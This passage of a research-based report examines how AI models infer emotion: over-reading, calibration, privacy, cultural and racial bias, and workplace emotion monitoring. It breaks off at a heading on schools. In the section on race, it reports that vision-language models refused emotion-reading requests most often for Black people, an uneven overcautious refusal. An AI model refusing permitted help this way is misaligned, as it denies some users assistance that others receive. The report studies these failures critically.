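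"Neutral" was among the five labels with the lowest scores for marker words. No word marks a sentence as neutral, and many unemotional sentences, such as "I'm afraid the shop closes at six", contain emotional words. A model that relies heavily on emotional words will tend to find emotion in text that has none.

The same weakness appears in smaller models. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) tested seven open models from 2024 on 36,308 comments from GoEmotions. Given the full list of 28 labels, the six larger models chose the right one between 20.6% and 26.5% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have beaten all six, because 35% of the comments carried that label. Even if all the best model's correct answers were "neutral", it still failed to give that label to about a quarter of the neutral comments.

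Iyer and colleagues also examined how the models represented the comments internally. When they grouped these representations without using the emotion labels, the clearest division was between roughly positive and roughly negative comments. A simple classifier could still extract some information about specific emotions, but the representations were organised less strongly around them. The EmoBank results are similar. The models' ratings correlated with readers' ratings at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence, but at most 0.34 for arousal and dominance. A model's judgement that a message sounds unhappy is therefore better supported than its judgement that the author is ashamed.

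When a model picks the wrong negative emotion, its errors follow a pattern. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, searched several Gemma and Llama models for "features", patterns of internal activity that represent particular concepts. They switched off individual features to see how the model's answer changed. Answers of "fear" depended on a few strong features. Answers of "disgust" depended on many weak ones, which tended to be active at the same time as the features for anger and were often outweighed by them. This helps explain why models mistake disgust for anger, an error that could matter to a security team looking for threats. The experiment offered the models six emotions and no neutral option, so it cannot explain why they find emotion in neutral text.

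### What calibration gained

If a model predictably overuses "disapproval", its builders can correct the output without retraining the model. Inoshita and colleagues tried three such corrections, fitting each on four-fifths of the Reddit comments and testing it on the rest. Temperature scaling uses a single factor to make all of a model's answers more or less spread out. Bias correction subtracts each label's average excess. Isotonic regression, the most flexible method, learns a separate curve for each label that converts the model's rate into the rate expected from readers, without changing how the texts rank on that label.

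Isotonic regression worked best for the three models with strong biases. It cut the divergence by 12.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It made Qwen3-8B slightly worse, and even the best method for that model improved it by less than 1%.

These gains are modest. Calibration can lower a model's overall rate of "annoyance" labels, but it can't help the model identify which of two similar comments came from someone who was annoyed. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model with extra training on GoEmotions, had a divergence of 0.30 without correction, though its training data may have included some of the test comments.

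Calibration also requires labelled texts similar to the ones the system will judge. A company analysing its own support tickets could produce them, but someone who asks a chatbot whether their boss sounds annoyed doesn't have them. Even then, a correction fitted to readers' labels would at best bring the answer closer to a typical reader's.

The models' uncertainty also had little to do with how difficult the text was. Their answers varied only slightly more where human readers disagreed, with a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa. A model may therefore answer almost as consistently on a comment that could reasonably mean three things as on a plain "thank you", which is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a model abstaining when it is unsure.

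### Is over-reading shrinking?

The best evidence of improvement comes from *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot asked people in the UK and the US about a recent event that had mattered to them emotionally, then assembled their answers into a short story. The participants then chose the emotions they had felt from ten positive and ten negative groups. For 500 of the 1,000 stories, five other people each guessed what the participant had chosen. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the same guesses. Precision and recall from this test appear below beside those of the 2024 models, but the two tests used different texts and labels, so only comparisons within each test are fair.

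| Test | Who judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all labels | Matched strangers | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues, all labels | Five 2024 models, by vote | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Sun and colleagues, negative emotions | Other people | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Sun and colleagues, negative emotions | GPT-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Sun and colleagues, negative emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
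| Sun and colleagues, positive emotions | Other people | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sun and colleagues, positive emotions | GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Sun and colleagues, positive emotions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The 2024 models found more emotions than people did at the same precision, and so made more false attributions. On negative emotions, the newer models found about as many as people did and were right more often. They named some of these emotions less often than the writers themselves did. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each named anger about two-thirds as often as writers did, calculated by dividing recall by precision.

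Both models still clearly over-read some positive emotions. By the same calculation, Claude named love, closeness or trust about 1.7 times as often as the writers did, and sympathy or compassion about 2.8 times as often. The figures for GPT-5.2 are 1.6 and 2.3. When either model attributed sympathy to a writer, it was wrong nearly four times out of five. Human readers were no more precise about sympathy, but they attributed it much less often.

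The test also doesn't cover the situation in which earlier models did worst. Every story concerns an emotional event, and many state the writer's feelings outright because the chatbot asked how the event had left them feeling. The results don't show how GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 would handle a message about slides. GPT-5.4-mini, the closest available comparison, still under-used "neutral", but it is a small model and was judged against readers' labels. A better test would give current models ordinary messages labelled by the people who wrote them, including many that the writers considered neutral.

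Having models choose emotions from a list may also make them look better than they are in ordinary use, where most people get prose. Sun and colleagues asked the models to answer questions about each event as if they were the writer. One writer, whose team had lost a big game, said they had not been in control because they were only watching from home. Claude, answering as this writer, described feeling "completely powerless and frustrated". Sun and colleagues noticed that such exaggeration was common. When they added a model's own answers to the story, its predictions of negative emotions got worse, by 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-5.2 on an F1 score calculated story by story. Still, the models often understood the situation. Human judges found the two models' answers consistent with the writer's about 57% of the time, compared with 45% for answers from other people.

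However, models do not always overstate emotion. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, removed emotion words from more than 33,000 Reddit posts and asked models to restore them. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the models that could follow written instructions, found the exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar examples. The strongest models overused "anxious" and "overwhelmed", but they also replaced "furious" with "angry" and "terrified" with "afraid". They seem to have relied on a small set of familiar words, some too strong for the context and some too weak.

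Shu and colleagues also showed how hard such errors are to notice. They took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word and the author's differed in meaning, and asked three emotion experts to choose between them without knowing which was which. The majority chose the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. An inference can therefore sound right to a specialist when it is not what the person said they felt. The experts often disagreed with one another, so this is not evidence that GPT-4o understands people better than they understand themselves.

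Instructions can encourage models to infer emotion more cautiously. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest to estimate how writers rated their own mood. In early trials, the models tended to give ratings that were too strong, so the team told them to choose the weakest value that the text supported. The final system, based on GPT-5, reached a correlation of 0.67 with the writers' ratings for valence and 0.55 for arousal. The main results do not separate the effect of that instruction from the rest of the design.

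Better models will still lack information that the writer left out. Bagdon and colleagues trained a model on the posts in their collection, and it matched the writers' labels with an F1 of 0.51. When they replaced the text of each post with the writer's description of the event behind it, the score rose to 0.60. Human readers also did better when they understood the event, with an F1 of 0.61 on the quarter of posts where they understood it best and 0.34 on the quarter where they understood it worst.

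### Inferring what people did not disclose

Someone may ask a chatbot for meals that take no effort, mention being awake at four in the morning, and ask for help turning down an invitation. They have not said that they are depressed, but each message makes it easier to suspect. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text, and others in which they identified wording associated with isolation and hopelessness. It argues that a list of what users have disclosed understates their exposure, because it leaves out what can be inferred from their conversations.

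How worrying such results are depends on where the text comes from. A model that detects depression in posts to a support forum has found something the writers went there to discuss. Detecting it in work emails or recipe requests would be harder, and a much clearer intrusion. The contest that Hryhoryeva and colleagues won is also limited as a test of privacy, because its writers were answering the question "How are you feeling?" Shu and colleagues came closer to testing for undisclosed feeling by removing the emotion words from Reddit posts, but the users had written the rest of each post to explain that feeling.

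The second part of the contest was to forecast how a writer's mood would change by the next entry, and it shows that a system may not need new text to do this. The best system that Hryhoryeva and colleagues built ignored the writing and used only each person's recent ratings and a learned profile of that person. Its forecasts correlated with the actual changes at about 0.68 for both valence and arousal. Much of this probably reflects people's tendency to return to their usual mood after an extreme one, since a simple formula based on the previous rating did nearly as well. Still, a company that records its users' moods could make forecasts that those users never agreed to.

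People also express emotions other than the ones they feel. In about a tenth of the posts that Bagdon and colleagues studied, the main emotion the writer had felt during the event differed from the main one the post expressed. Writers often left out negative feelings but rarely added new ones. On these posts, F1 was lower than overall by 0.21 for the model and 0.25 for human readers.

That drop has two possible explanations, because Bagdon and colleagues scored the model's answers against the emotion each writer meant to express. The mixed signals may have confused the model, or it may sometimes have named a feeling that the writer had but left out. The test would count such an answer as an error, but in real use it would violate the writer's privacy. Researchers could check which explanation is right, because the dataset labels both the felt and the expressed emotion for every post.

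The most private feelings may also be the easiest to infer, since the text models El-Tawil and colleagues tested agreed best with speakers' own ratings of valence on the most personal subjects. Those speakers knew they were taking part in research on emotion, whereas someone writing to a colleague or a chatbot may not expect anyone to analyse their mood.

When a writer labels their own emotional-sounding post "neutral" and a model labels it "sadness", it can be impossible for an outsider to tell which of the two senses of over-inference applies. The model may have added a feeling that was never there or uncovered one that the writer preferred not to admit. Only the writer knows which, and pressing them for an answer would mean asking them to disclose what they had chosen to leave out.

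## Are some cultures and groups misread more than others?

Emotion inference systems misread some groups more often than others, and the kind of error can differ too. For example, a system might name anger far too often for one group but not for another.

An employer who checks only an emotion classifier's average scores can miss a large bias against one group. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested classifiers on tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and on tweets with few or none. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, had an average precision of 0.35 and recall of 0.79 on the tweets with many AAVE features, almost the same as on the whole sample (0.33 and 0.82). Yet it wrongly found anger in 60% of the AAVE tweets that annotators had not labelled angry, compared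 with 25% of the other tweets.

Low accuracy and a tilt towards one emotion also cause different harms. A chatbot with low accuracy for Chinese users will give many of them unhelpful replies. A security system that more often misreads Black people as angry will send guards to more of them, even if its overall accuracy is the same for every group.

### Where the bias comes from

The list of labels can introduce bias before any training. The GoEmotions list includes "embarrassment" and "remorse" but neither "shame" nor "guilt". It also has no label for *saudade*, a Portuguese word for longing for someone or something absent, so a system using the list would have to call that feeling sadness, love or desire. People also differ in how they distinguish between emotions. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) uses data from ISEAR, a 1990s survey in which students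 from many countries described emotional events. One student declined to describe an occasion of guilt because they saw "very little difference between shame and guilt". A test that marks "shame" as wrong when the expected answer is "guilt" relies on a distinction this student did not make.

Annotators' own norms also affect the labels. The GoEmotions dataset, for example, records how readers in India understood comments on an American website. In Dorn and colleagues' experiment, annotators who did not speak AAVE saw more disgust in the AAVE tweets than the African American annotators who spoke it.

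Cultures also have display norms, social rules about what emotions people may show, to whom and how strongly. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that Western cultures tend to value excited states, while East Asian cultures tend to value calm ones. A system that has learned to expect happy people to look excited could mistake a contented person for an indifferent one.

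General language models learn which feelings go with which events from text that is mostly English and Western and that contains stereotypes. *Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) examined emotion detectors built on older language models and found that T5 tended to predict intense anger for sentences about African Americans, and GPT-2 tended to predict intense fear for sentences about Muslims.

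The same message can make a system less accurate for one group and push its errors in one direction. According to Dorn and colleagues, White readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult, while in African American communities it often signals banter. Suppose that 100 people in each of two communities send a friend this message, and that 80 are annoyed in the first but only 10 in the second, where the other 90 are amused (these numbers are invented). A system trained on the first community's messages labels every sender "annoyed". It is right about 80 people in the first community and 10 in the second, where all 90 of its errors are false reports of annoyance. If its builders adjusted it to the second community's norm, it would label everyone there "amused" and be right about 90 people, but it would miss all 10 who were annoyed.

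### Six models and fifteen nationalities

Turdubaeva and Lee tested how well general models read people from different countries. They used a survey that had asked students to describe an occasion when they felt a particular emotion, so the correct answers came from the students themselves, not observers. They took 350 events from each of 15 countries, 50 for each of seven emotions (joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt). Six models from 2024 then judged every event under 15 nationality personas. For example, a prompt might tell the model it was a person from Zambia and ask which of the seven emotions it would feel in that situation.

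Overall accuracy ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 depending on the model and persona, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. The persona made little difference. GPT-4o, for example, scored between 0.72 and 0.75 under all 15 personas. The country where the event happened mattered much more, and every model did worst on events from China.

| Model | All events | Chinese events, all personas | Chinese events, Chinese persona |
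|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The results only partly fit an obvious explanation, that training data from the English-speaking world helps models understand Western students. All six models did better on events from India and Honduras than on events from the United States. GPT-4o was equally accurate on events from Malawi and Austria (0.80), and no better on events from Sweden than on those from Zambia (0.69).

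Translation may explain some of the trouble with the Chinese events. The models received every event in English, and some of the Chinese ones are only a few words long. Turdubaeva and Lee leave it to future research to separate the effects of translation from those of culture.

The design of the test also makes some answers look worse than they are. One Chinese student was angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China. GPT-4o answered "joy" when playing an American, an Australian, a Bulgarian, a Dutch person or an Indian. "Joy" is wrong about the student, but an Australian has no reason to be angry about China's medals. The prompt asked what the persona would feel, but the answer was scored against what the student had felt. A fairer comparison includes only cases in which the persona and the student came from the same country. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy for China was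 0.67, still the lowest of the 15 countries, but Zambia (0.68) and Sweden (0.70) were only slightly higher.

Some errors with Chinese events are harder to excuse. A student reported anger after being sexually assaulted on a bus while other passengers laughed. Under the same five personas, GPT-4o answered "fear", "sadness" or "shame". Anger seems an unsurprising response in any country. A counselling chatbot that made this mistake could treat a person with a grievance as someone who mainly needed comfort.

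The models confused shame and guilt more often than any other pair of emotions. Turdubaeva and Lee cite research that links shame to collectivist societies, such as China, where it helps to hold groups together, and guilt to individualist ones, such as Sweden, where it marks personal responsibility. When a Chinese student reported shame at failing an exam through laziness, GPT-4o answered "guilt" under four of the five personas. Turdubaeva and Lee think the model replaced a concern about losing face with a private moral failure. But when another Chinese student reported guilt after saying something inappropriate in public, GPT-4o answered "shame" under all five. These two cases suggest that the model confuses the two emotions in both directions, rather than always choosing the supposedly Western one.

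Across all 15 countries, the models also differ in which emotions they name too often or too rarely. Judging by recall divided by precision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named shame about 1.6 times as often as the students did, and guilt about 0.6 times as often. For GPT-4o, the ratios were about 0.7 for shame and 1.2 for guilt. GPT-4o also named sadness about 1.6 times as often as the students did, and Mistral 7B about 2.4 times. If a company replaced one of these models with another, its customers could appear to have become more ashamed or less sad when they had not changed.

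### Expressing emotion in the United States and Latin America

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested how models express emotion when they play members of a culture. The results show whether a model knows the norms it would need to interpret what a Mexican or an American wrote. They don't show how often it would misread that person, because the study didn't test how well models recognise emotion.

A survey by Salvador and colleagues asked 598 European Americans and Latin Americans how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express "engaging" emotions, which tie people together, such as friendly feelings and guilt, more strongly than "disengaging" ones, which assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans said the opposite. Researchers repeated the survey with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5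 Flash, which answered the same questions as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile.

All six models expressed engaging emotions more strongly for every nationality. This pattern was accurate for the Latin Americans but not for the European Americans, even though European Americans are well represented in the training data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the training that makes chatbots agreeable, which rewards warmth towards the user.

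The models also made each culture too uniform. To measure this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of points that people or models used on the six-point scale:

N = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers at point *k*. If half the answers were 5 and half were 6, N would be 2. If all six points were equally common, N would be 6. For people's answers, N averaged 4.94 for the United States and 5.26 for both Mexico and Chile. For the models' answers, it averaged 2.79, 3.3 and 3.23, respectively. Raising the models' "temperature", which makes their answers more random, did not consistently bring those answers closer to people's.

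The main experiment used Spanish for the Mexican and Chilean personas, as the survey had. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues switched to English, all six models unexpectedly matched the human patterns better overall, by between 1 and 4 points on a scale from −9 to 9, although DeepSeek R1 and Mistral 7B did worse on one of the comparisons. The training data may contain more about Latin American culture in English than in Spanish, and many Latin Americans speak both languages. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that their result may conflict with an earlier comparison of English and Spanish prompts about Mexico, so it is too early to conclude that English is better in general. But a company can't assume that a chatbot will interpret Latin American users correctly just because its Spanish is fluent.

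### Race and skin colour

In 2018 Lauren Rhue, a researcher at the University of Maryland, ran two commercial face-reading programs on photographs of professional basketball players. *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, published in The Conversation, reports that on average Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's Face API rated them three times as contemptuous. In one pair of photographs, Face++ detected smiles on both Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, but it scored Collison nearly as high for anger as for happiness.

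Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, found that Face++ rated Black players angrier than other players even when their smiles were equally wide. Microsoft's program rated Black players more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened. Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the test cannot establish how accurate either program was, but a gap between people with equal smiles is good evidence of bias. At work, such bias would put an extra burden on Black staff. Rhue told Smith Brain Trust (2022) that a Black sales assistant might need a huge smile to come across as pleasant.

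Those programs are old, but newer models have a similar bias. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models that accept images, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, using 2,100 ISEAR events and 400 photographs of Asian, Black, Latin and white people with neutral faces. The models named the main emotion a person would feel during an event. Some prompts gave the person's race and gender in words, some showed only a photograph, and some did both. The event stayed the same across groups, so any difference came from the model's associations with race or gender.

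When the prompt stated race in words, the models attributed anger to Black people about 1.4 times as often as to Asian people. They attributed shame most often to Asian people, and guilt about 1.4 times as often to white people as to Latin people. Nearly all of these differences were statistically significant, but that means little compared with their size, because the researchers ran each text prompt 50 times and repetition makes even small differences significant.

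The gaps were much smaller when the models saw only a photograph, even though they could identify the person's race 77% of the time. Words such as "Black male" seem to trigger stereotypes more strongly than a face does. Among photographs of Black people, the models still attributed the most anger to those with the darkest skin, although this comparison used only 16 photographs of each skin tone for each gender.

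Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, found a similar effect of words when models judged politeness. Models were far more likely to call a remark "very offensive" if the prompt attributed it to a Black person. However, Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao (2022), in *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms*, found less bias in text than in sound or video. The findings are compatible if the text in their experiment was what people said, since a transcript does not usually state the speaker's race. Removing racial labels from prompts is therefore a simple precaution, though it will not remove bias that comes from how the speaker talks.

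A model's explanation can make a stereotype sound like insight. Kamruzzaman and colleagues gave LLaVA, one of the four models they tested, a photograph of an Asian woman and told it that she had been separated from her family for a long time. It answered "sadness", which is reasonable, but explained that deportation or migration might have caused the separation, though nothing in the event suggested either.

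All four models sometimes declined to answer, and they did so most often for Black people. Declining can protect someone from a stereotyped reading, but it is also unequal treatment if a model helps white users understand a difficult conversation and refuses Black users the same help.

### Dialect

The way people write can affect an emotion inference even if the system has no information about their race. Dorn and colleagues collected 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles County between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as the "be" in "I be out every Friday", which marks a habit. Twelve annotators labelled a sample of 875 tweets. Only the three African American annotators who spoke AAVE decided the labels for tweets with many of its features.

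GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate model they tested, falsely found anger 2.8 times as often in the AAVE tweets as in the others, and missed joy four times as often. Its average error rates were fairly low: it found anger in about 12% of tweets that had none and missed joy in about 9% of joyful ones. SpanEmo's 60% rate of false anger is more alarming, but it depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. They counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05, and a stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms for everyone.

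Swearing explains part of the bias. In "I divorced his ass", the last two words mean little more than "him". The African American annotators mostly read such phrases in context, while the other annotators and the models linked them more strongly with anger and disgust. The models' labels for these two emotions were also closer to those of the annotators who did not speak AAVE than to those of the annotators who did.

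The African American annotators found more of every emotion than the others did, except disgust in the AAVE tweets. Because they were more likely than the others to call a tweet angry, the false anger is harder to dismiss as a product of the labels. But there were only three of them, and none had written the tweets.

Dorn and colleagues also compared the predictions with census data. Across neighbourhoods, predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.51). These correlations alone are weak evidence of bias, because people in some neighbourhoods may have had more to be angry about. But combined with the false alarms in the labelled tweets, they are a good reason not to use such software to map emotions across a city. A police force or health department could easily mistake a difference in dialect for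 a difference in hostility or distress.

### Gender, religion and disability

In *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024), Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues studied which emotions language models attribute to men and women. According to Turdubaeva and Lee, the models overwhelmingly predicted sadness for women and anger for men. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found much the same pattern in newer models, even when the only clue to gender was a neutral face. But when the prompt stated race and gender in words, these newer models did not attribute more sadness to Black women than to Black men, an exception that testing gender and race separately would have missed.

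If a system relies on gender stereotypes, it may label a woman sad when she is furious about a cancelled order, and the company may send her sympathy instead of a refund. A man with the same complaint might get the refund but no offer of support.

*Divine LLaMAs* (2024), a second study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, found that models represented the major Western religions with more nuance and often stigmatised Judaism and Islam. Research on ethnicity suggests that such associations depend on the model's language. *Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022) compared sentiment systems in English, Spanish and Arabic, and found that English models rated sentences about Arabs as more fearful, while Arabic models rated the same sentences as less fearful.

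Many of these tests use sentences about a group, not messages that its members wrote. A model that associates Muslims with fear might not misread a Muslim's email about a late delivery, especially if the email gives no hint of religion. The risk of misreading is greater when the system has a user profile or a photograph, or when the message is about religion.

Disability has had much less attention. None of the large tests of race, nationality or dialect described here compared disabled people with others. Errors are likely when a disabled person shows emotion in ways a system does not expect. Parkinson's disease can make a face less mobile, so a program that expects happy people to smile may see a contented patient as unhappy or bored. An autistic person may write bluntly without any hostility. Mohammad's warning that systems treat uncommon ways of showing emotion as abnormal is especially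 relevant here. A system could also be biased towards "neutral" and overlook a disabled person's pain or distress. Race and gender audits would not detect these errors, and a company that relied on them might assume that its product was unbiased.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Using annotators who resemble the writers helps a little. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the matched strangers found slightly more of the writers' emotions than the unmatched ones did, but the difference in precision was not statistically significant. Each group had too few people to tell whether age, gender or race mattered most.

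The benefit of using local annotators may be larger where groups use language differently. The African American annotators in Dorn and colleagues' experiment agreed with one another about anger more than the other annotators did (0.71 against 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their labels exposed mistakes by the models, many of which would have counted as correct under the usual procedure of checking against outsiders' labels. Local annotators may therefore be more useful for testing a system than for improving it, though asking the people who wrote the texts would be better still.

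More diverse training data has had modest effects so far. Latimer, which is built on GPT and trained further on sources such as oral histories and community publications, wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in AAVE tweets as in others, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. It missed joy 3.5 times as often in AAVE tweets, compared with 4 times for GPT-4o-mini. Latimer was also slightly less accurate overall than GPT-4o-mini. Its extra training was not specifically about emotion, so training on tweets labelled for emotion by their own authors could still bring larger gains.

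It is uncertain whether training systems on data in people's own language would reduce bias. The opposite ratings of sentences about Arabs in English and Arabic show that changing the language can reverse a bias, but the Arabic models were not necessarily right. The experiment with Spanish prompts is also inconclusive, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues changed the language of the question, not the training data. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical systems on data in different languages, then compare their answers with people's own reports.

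Persona prompts are the easiest remedy to apply but the least reliable. On Chinese events, a Chinese persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy from an average of 0.62 to 0.67, or about 17 more correct answers out of 350. It also helped DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, but made Mistral and Qwen2.5 slightly worse. Qwen was developed in China, so a model's country of origin doesn't guarantee that a persona from that country will help.

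When Turdubaeva and Lee told DeepSeek where the author came from, rather than asking it to play a part, its average accuracy on Chinese events stayed at 0.63. Li and colleagues also found no change in median F1, which was 0.40 with and without demographic details in the prompt.

### Does cultural tailoring create new stereotypes?

Researchers disagree about what a fair system would do. Kamruzzaman and colleagues think a model should attribute the same emotion to everyone in the same situation unless race or gender is relevant. Turdubaeva and Lee want models to take people's cultural background into account. A model that predicted more shame for Asian people would be biased under the first standard but might count as culturally sensitive under the second.

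The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Kamruzzaman and colleagues distinguish race and gender from culture and religion, which involve shared values that can shape what people feel. An upbringing in which exam results reflect on the whole family might be evidence that someone will feel ashamed of failing an exam, but their skin colour is not. In practice, though, a system rarely has information about someone's upbringing. If it uses their name, face, language or location as a substitute for culture, it is back to guessing from race or nationality.

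Evidence suggests that tailoring models to a culture can produce caricature. Turdubaeva and Lee report that models gave more "shame" answers when playing Chinese people, and they warn that this can reinforce existing cultural patterns. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found a narrow range of answers, which also suggests caricature, since a model that relies on one image of a typical Mexican will serve most Mexicans badly. They also caution that class, region and migration divide each of the countries they studied, and that critics consider the contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures too simple.

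A system that ignores culture still has to interpret a remark like "You're a fool", and it will do so by the norms that dominate its training data. It is therefore tailored by default to people who share those norms, and it misreads other people more often.

Tailoring also raises a problem of consent. Turdubaeva and Lee suggest that systems could infer people's background from their location, language, fluency or writing style. A system would then be guessing someone's ethnicity or nationality in order to guess their feelings, and a person who objected to one guess would have reason to object to both. They also suggest letting users describe their own background, which avoids this problem and lets people say that they don't fit the usual pattern.

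Cultural knowledge is safer when a system uses it to add possible readings instead of choosing one. A system that treats "You're a fool" as either a possible insult or a possible joke has a reason to check the rest of the conversation, or to ask. If it instead replaces "annoyed" with "amused" for everyone in a community, it will be right more often, but it will misread the people there who really are annoyed.

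## Where are people's emotions monitored, and with what effects?

Accounts of emotion monitoring often mix systems in regular use with ones that were only tried out or exist only as patents. For a few others, the only evidence is an accusation that the company or government concerned disputes or has not directly answered.

| Status | At work | In schools, public places and government |
|---|---|---|
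| In use | Voice analysis in MetLife's call centres; analysis of staff messages at Delta | Webcam software in Hong Kong schools; analysis of online posts for US border officials |
| Trialled | Burger King's headset; Framery's office chairs; Humanyze's badges | Cameras at British railway stations; the iBorderCtrl border test |
| Patented | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta | |
| Alleged | A complaint about HireVue and Intuit | Tests on Uyghurs in Xinjiang |

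Nobody has a reliable count of the employers that infer emotions. *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) puts the share at over half of large American employers. But a year earlier, *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) had given 50% as an industry forecast for 2024, which is weak evidence of what employers went on to do. Nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor staff in some form, according to a figure from the consultancy Gartner in The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), but that includes logging keystrokes and tracking locations, neither of which requires inferring emotions.

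### Call centres, restaurants and offices

Call centres are the clearest example of regular use. The insurer MetLife has for years used software that analyses its agents' energy, pace and tone, according to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*. If an agent sounds tired, a coffee cup appears on the screen. A California Legislature analysis adds that the health insurer Humana has used the same technology, from Cogito, now part of Verint, and that supervisors receive a report on which agents got the most prompts. These reports mean that the prompts can affect an agent's job, rather than only serving as reminders.

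Burger King began testing a headset chatbot called Patty in 2026. Tech Brew describes it as rating workers' friendliness, while Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes it as tracking whether cashiers say please and thank you. If Patty only counts polite words, it isn't inferring emotion, and an unhappy cashier can still score well.

Other trials have used sensors. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* reports that the furniture maker Framery tested office chairs that measure heart rate, breathing and nervousness, though nervousness is an inference from the other two. At least four British employers, including Deloitte and parts of the National Health Service, tried Humanyze badges that estimate stress from the wearer's tone of voice. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring* reports that 90% of the workers opted in, which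 suggests that many people will accept such a device when they have a choice, though an employer's invitation may be hard to refuse.

The office company WeWork developed a prototype for tracking moods through cameras and microphones in its shared workspaces. The Irish Times reports that an uncomfortable smile was enough to earn a high happiness score and that the idea never took off.

### Job interviews, meetings and messages

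Many companies sell employers emotion inference for hiring. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), by University of Michigan researcher Nazanin Andalibi, cites an analysis of 229 vendors that offer it for employment. One such company, Imentiv, sells software that claims to read candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. Vendors' websites can't establish how many people lost a job because of these products.

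In the best-known complaint, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleges that Intuit, using the screening platform HireVue, denied a deaf employee a promotion, and that her rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. Even if the ACLU is right about the promotion, the software may have assessed her communication rather than her emotions.

An app called MorphCast analyses meeting participants' faces in real time and has an extension for Zoom. Ellen Cushing, a journalist at The Atlantic, ran it on herself during a meeting with her boss. The Decoder reports that it labelled her "amused", "determined" and "interested", and occasionally "impatient". The labels sound plausible, but a manager who saw "impatient" might hold it against her, whether or not it was true. MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to California after the EU banned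 most emotion inference at work.

Text is easier to monitor because the employer already stores it. The product Aware checks staff messages on Slack for "sentiment and toxicity". In 2024, Delta Air Lines confirmed to CNBC that it used Aware on its internal social platform, partly to follow trends in sentiment. Aware said its analytics did not name individuals, but group averages can still mislead. Three of the four language models that Inoshita and colleagues tested detected far more disapproval in Reddit comments than human readers did, and a similar bias would make a whole department look discontented.

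### What companies have patented

Microsoft has filed a patent to record body language and expressions in meetings. Amazon has filed one to track emotions through the voice, and Nvidia has filed one to infer them from audio. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (July 2026) described a Meta device that would record and transcribe a person's speech, then analyse their tone, pace, pauses and breathing.

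These filings are evidence of interest in the technology and of what inventors think employers want, but they don't show that it is in use, because companies never commercialise most of their patents. Andalibi and Karen Boyd studied 86 patent applications for emotion inference at work. The benefits inventors proposed included supporting wellbeing and keeping workplaces safe, but also helping employers decide whom to promote, whom to fire and who should do which task.

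### Schools

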